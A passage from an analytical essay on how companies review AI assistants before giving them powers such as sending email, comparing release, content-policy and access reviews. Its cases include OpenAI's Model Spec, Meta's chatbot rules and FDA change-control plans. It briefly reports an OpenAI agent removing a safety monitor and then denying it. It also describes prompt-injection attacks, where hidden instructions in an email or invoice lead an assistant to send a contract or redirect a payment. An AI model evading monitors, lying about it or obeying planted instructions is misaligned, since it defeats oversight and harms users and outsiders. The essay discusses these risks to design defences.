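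Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* listed sycophancy among the behaviours the company assesses.

User approval would be even weaker evidence for a decision about access. Many users would probably prefer an assistant that sends email without asking, because it saves them a click, but an A/B test of users would not include the people who receive the email.

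### Content-policy review

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and dozens of people have written parts of the text. Staff from many departments approve the final version. Changes often come from public feedback, problems staff find in testing, and new products. OpenAI usually aims to keep the document up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour.

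OpenAI tests compliance with a small set of scenarios that covers as much of the Spec as possible, and with more detailed tests on particular subjects. The evidence is therefore mostly about how a model responds to sample situations, which can't include everything that might arrive in a real mailbox.

A few rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are fixed, but most are defaults that developers or users can change. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that this remained true after OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company therefore organised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom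 America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI also dropped most of the detailed rules on style and expanded its guidance on side effects.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes two of the new examples. In one, a user who has told the model she is pregnant later asks for a message to her colleagues, which must not reveal the pregnancy. In the other, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed.

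The first example is clearly about content. The second is close to a limit on access, but it works only if the model detects the new bank details and queries them. A payment service with a fixed list of payees, which the fictional bank could use, would stop the payment even if the model missed them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, came closer still to access review. It called for the model and the user to agree on a scope for each task, including what the model could spend and when it had to stop. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in fields such as "allowed_tools" and "max_cost" so that software could enforce it. This is a good idea, but the user and the model would agree on the scope only when a task began, after the developer and the administrator had made the tools available.

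The 2025 version also had a fixed rule that the model must control side effects, such as sending emails and expanding permissions. OpenAI's 2026 revision lets users explicitly override this rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted the change but relayed an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it made no practical difference because of what users could already do. Even if that is right, a rule the user can waive does little to protect the person who receives the user's email. An administrator can protect outsiders, regardless of the user's instructions, by letting the assistant email only internal addresses.

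OpenAI kept the part of the old rule that requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if it seems to be in a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. If models did this reliably, incidents like those in Anthropic's cyber tests, where Claude was told it was in a simulation, would be less likely. OpenAI also added a rule against delegating work to get around a restriction, and a section on oversight under which the model should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

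OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A week before the revision, as Constantin noted, the company said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A rule against such behaviour should make it rarer, but the agent could not have removed the monitor if it had lacked permission to change it.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

Compliance tests don't help when the rule itself is bad. In August 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta standards that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, calling them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

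A chatbot that followed these standards perfectly would have passed any test based on them. Approval from several departments didn't prevent the mistake either, perhaps because each relied on the others to object. The rules changed only after a journalist obtained them. OpenAI publishes its rules, which gives outsiders a better chance to object before a bad rule does harm, though someone still has to notice the problem and the company has to listen.

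Within weeks, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Meta first changed what the chatbots could say and later restricted who could use them.

The case is also a good reason not to replace content review with access review. These chatbots did not need an email account or payment rights to harm a child, so a reviewer who looked only at tools and permissions would have found little to object to.

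### One send button, three reviews

Suppose a company is about to let its email assistant send messages. If the mail service responds slowly, the assistant might keep retrying and send a customer the same message five times. It might mention the user's pregnancy in a note to colleagues. Or it might follow instructions hidden in a stranger's email and send the stranger a contract.

Release engineers would probably catch the first problem, since Google's launch engineers already look at how software behaves when it retries a request. Content reviewers would probably catch the second. Both groups could miss the third. The email arrives promptly, which satisfies the engineers, and a polite note with a contract attached breaks no rule about wording.

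| | Release review | Content-policy review | Access review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does sending work reliably, and can the company switch it off? | What may the assistant write, and when should it ask first? | Should it be able to send, from which account and to whom? |
| Evidence | Load tests, error rates, a trial with some users | Responses to sample requests, expert judgement | Attacks with planted instructions, a list of everything the assistant can reach, tests of the limits |
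| Who signs | Launch engineers or the service's owner | Staff from several departments | The developer for the tool, the customer's administrators for the account |
| Typical failure | A customer gets the same email five times | Colleagues learn about the pregnancy | A stranger gets the contract |
| What the company can reverse | The new version, often within a day | The instructions within hours, the model's training more slowly | The permission, almost at once |
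| What it can't reverse | The annoyance | The disclosure | The theft, and whatever the thief does next |

In each case, the company can reverse its decision more easily than its consequences. But a phased rollout does much less to limit the damage in the third case. If only 1% of users have the send button, far fewer people are exposed, but an attacker who finds one of them can steal just as much from that person. Restricting the assistant to addresses the user has already written to would reduce the harm for everyone who has the button.

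The reviews also affect one another. If a rule requires the model to ask before sending an attachment, the access reviewer has less risk to consider. A cap on daily messages, which an access reviewer might impose to limit theft, would also limit the damage from a faulty retry. Holding the three reviews in complete isolation is therefore inefficient, even though they need different evidence.

### OpenAI's division of persuasion risks

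A company can also move a category of risk from one kind of review to another. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the areas tracked by its Preparedness Framework. The framework tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe and new, with harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit because the framework covers only severe harms. It also argued that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions.

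OpenAI now handles persuasion in other ways. The Model Spec rules out using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views, the company's usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for misuse such as covert influence operations. This approach is reasonable for a model that only writes text, because one persuasive letter is hard to connect to a catastrophe and a ban on certain uses is easier to apply than a threshold for how persuasive a model may be.

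The division works less well once a model has tools. An agent that drafts one letter for a campaigner has some influence, but the same model has far more with a bulk mailing tool, a list of 100,000 voters and 50 social media accounts. The content policy team sets rules for what the agent writes and does, and investigators usually get involved after the messages have gone out. Neither group decides whether the agent may use 50 accounts or how many people it may contact in a day.

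OpenAI has since brought harmful manipulation into its Frontier Governance Framework. When a company moves a risk out of one review, it should say who will now decide on access to the tools that worsen it. For persuasion, those tools are mainly accounts, mailing lists and advertising budgets.

### Changes approved in advance for medical devices

Like AI developers, makers of medical devices that use AI want to keep improving a product after it has been reviewed. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The maker specifies the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. It can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

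For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from more types of scanner. The plan would state how accurate each new version must be for the maker to release it. The maker could not use the same plan to let the program choose treatments, because that would be a new use.

A company could write a similar plan for its email assistant:

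1. The assistant only drafts emails, and people check every recipient.
2. After 3,000 varied drafts without a wrong recipient, it may send email to colleagues.
3. After it has also passed a set of prompt injection tests, it may reply to outsiders who have written to the user before.
4. If it sends an unauthorised email, or if the developer replaces the model, it goes back to drafting.

The figure of 3,000 comes from a simple calculation. If the assistant chose a wrong recipient once in 1,000 emails, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 3,000 would be

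0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A clean record would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower, if the drafts resemble the emails the assistant will later send.

The main advantage of such a plan is that the company chooses the pass mark before it sees the results. When OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update, it had to weigh its testers' doubts against good scores just before launch. If it had decided earlier what would count as a failure, it might have given those doubts more weight.

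Unlike a medical scanner, however, an email assistant faces attackers who will change their emails until one fools it. A clean record with ordinary mail is weak evidence that the assistant will resist them, so the third step needs separate tests, which the company has to update as attackers learn. A new tool can also be dangerous in combination with tools the assistant already has, and a plan for the email tool alone would not cover that risk.

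No regulator equivalent to the FDA oversees AI access to ordinary inboxes. If the product team both writes and approves the test plan, it may choose tests it expects to pass. The customer's security staff could approve the plan instead, since they know which mailboxes are sensitive and gain less from the launch.

Approval in advance is therefore best for widening a kind of access the assistant already has, such as from internal to external email. Granting payment rights or administrator credentials is more like the program starting to choose treatments, and should get a new review.

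### A separate review or more questions in existing ones

Google's figures give a rough idea of how many staff a separate access review would need. One launch engineer handled 350 launches in three and a half years, or about 100 a year, and new members of the team needed about six months of training. If a company had 70 launches a week and gave each one an access review at the same pace, it would need about 36 reviewers. But most launches don't change what a system can reach. If one in 20 did (an invented figure), two reviewers would be enough. The number needed depends on how well the company can identify the launches that change access.

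Delay could be a more serious problem. Google found that engineers tend to sidestep a process they consider too burdensome, especially when short of time. By 2009, despite the launch team's efforts to limit bureaucracy, the difficulty of launching a small new service had become legendary inside the company. Asking teams a few questions that they answer honestly would be better than requiring an access review that they avoid.

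Adding access questions to the release checklist would take less work. Teams already fill it in, and *Reliable Launches at Scale* (Kirsch, 2017) describes how Google later turned its checklist into a self-service tool. Software could also do part of the access review by comparing a new version's permissions with the old version's and flagging any additions. The company would then not have to rely on a product team to realise that its new button matters for access.

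The drawback is that release reviewers have different expertise. Google's launch engineers belong to its reliability organisation, which rewards them for putting reliability first. They are well placed to ask whether an email service can handle a surge in traffic, but they may not know how an instruction hidden in an invoice could make an AI system redirect a payment. A question about access in a release review could easily become a formality.

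Extra questions are also useless if a bad answer can't stop the launch. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's testers could raise doubts about the model's behaviour, but the company did not yet formally treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release. If access is one of 50 items and the other 49 look fine, a launch team will be tempted to leave a bad answer to fix later.

Separate reviews have the opposite problem, because each group can assume another has dealt with the risk. Release engineers may think the content rules will stop the assistant from forwarding a contract. Policy staff may think an administrator has limited the recipients, and the administrator may trust the developer's tests. Anthropic and Irregular left an internet connection open in much the same way, although only two organisations were involved.

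On balance, companies should use the release process to find changes in access, but someone outside that process should decide on the serious ones. The first item on the release checklist could be whether the system can now read, change, send or spend anything it couldn't before. If it can't, the release goes ahead as usual. If the change falls within an already approved plan, the team records it and continues.

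A new privileged channel, or a new combination of private data and a way to send it out, should go to a reviewer outside the product team who has the power to refuse it. That reviewer should also see the content rules and the rollback plan, since both affect how much damage a mistake could do. In a small company, the reviewer might be the head of security, spending an hour on it. One person should be responsible for the permission as a whole, including the decision to renew it, so that the three groups can't each leave it to the others.
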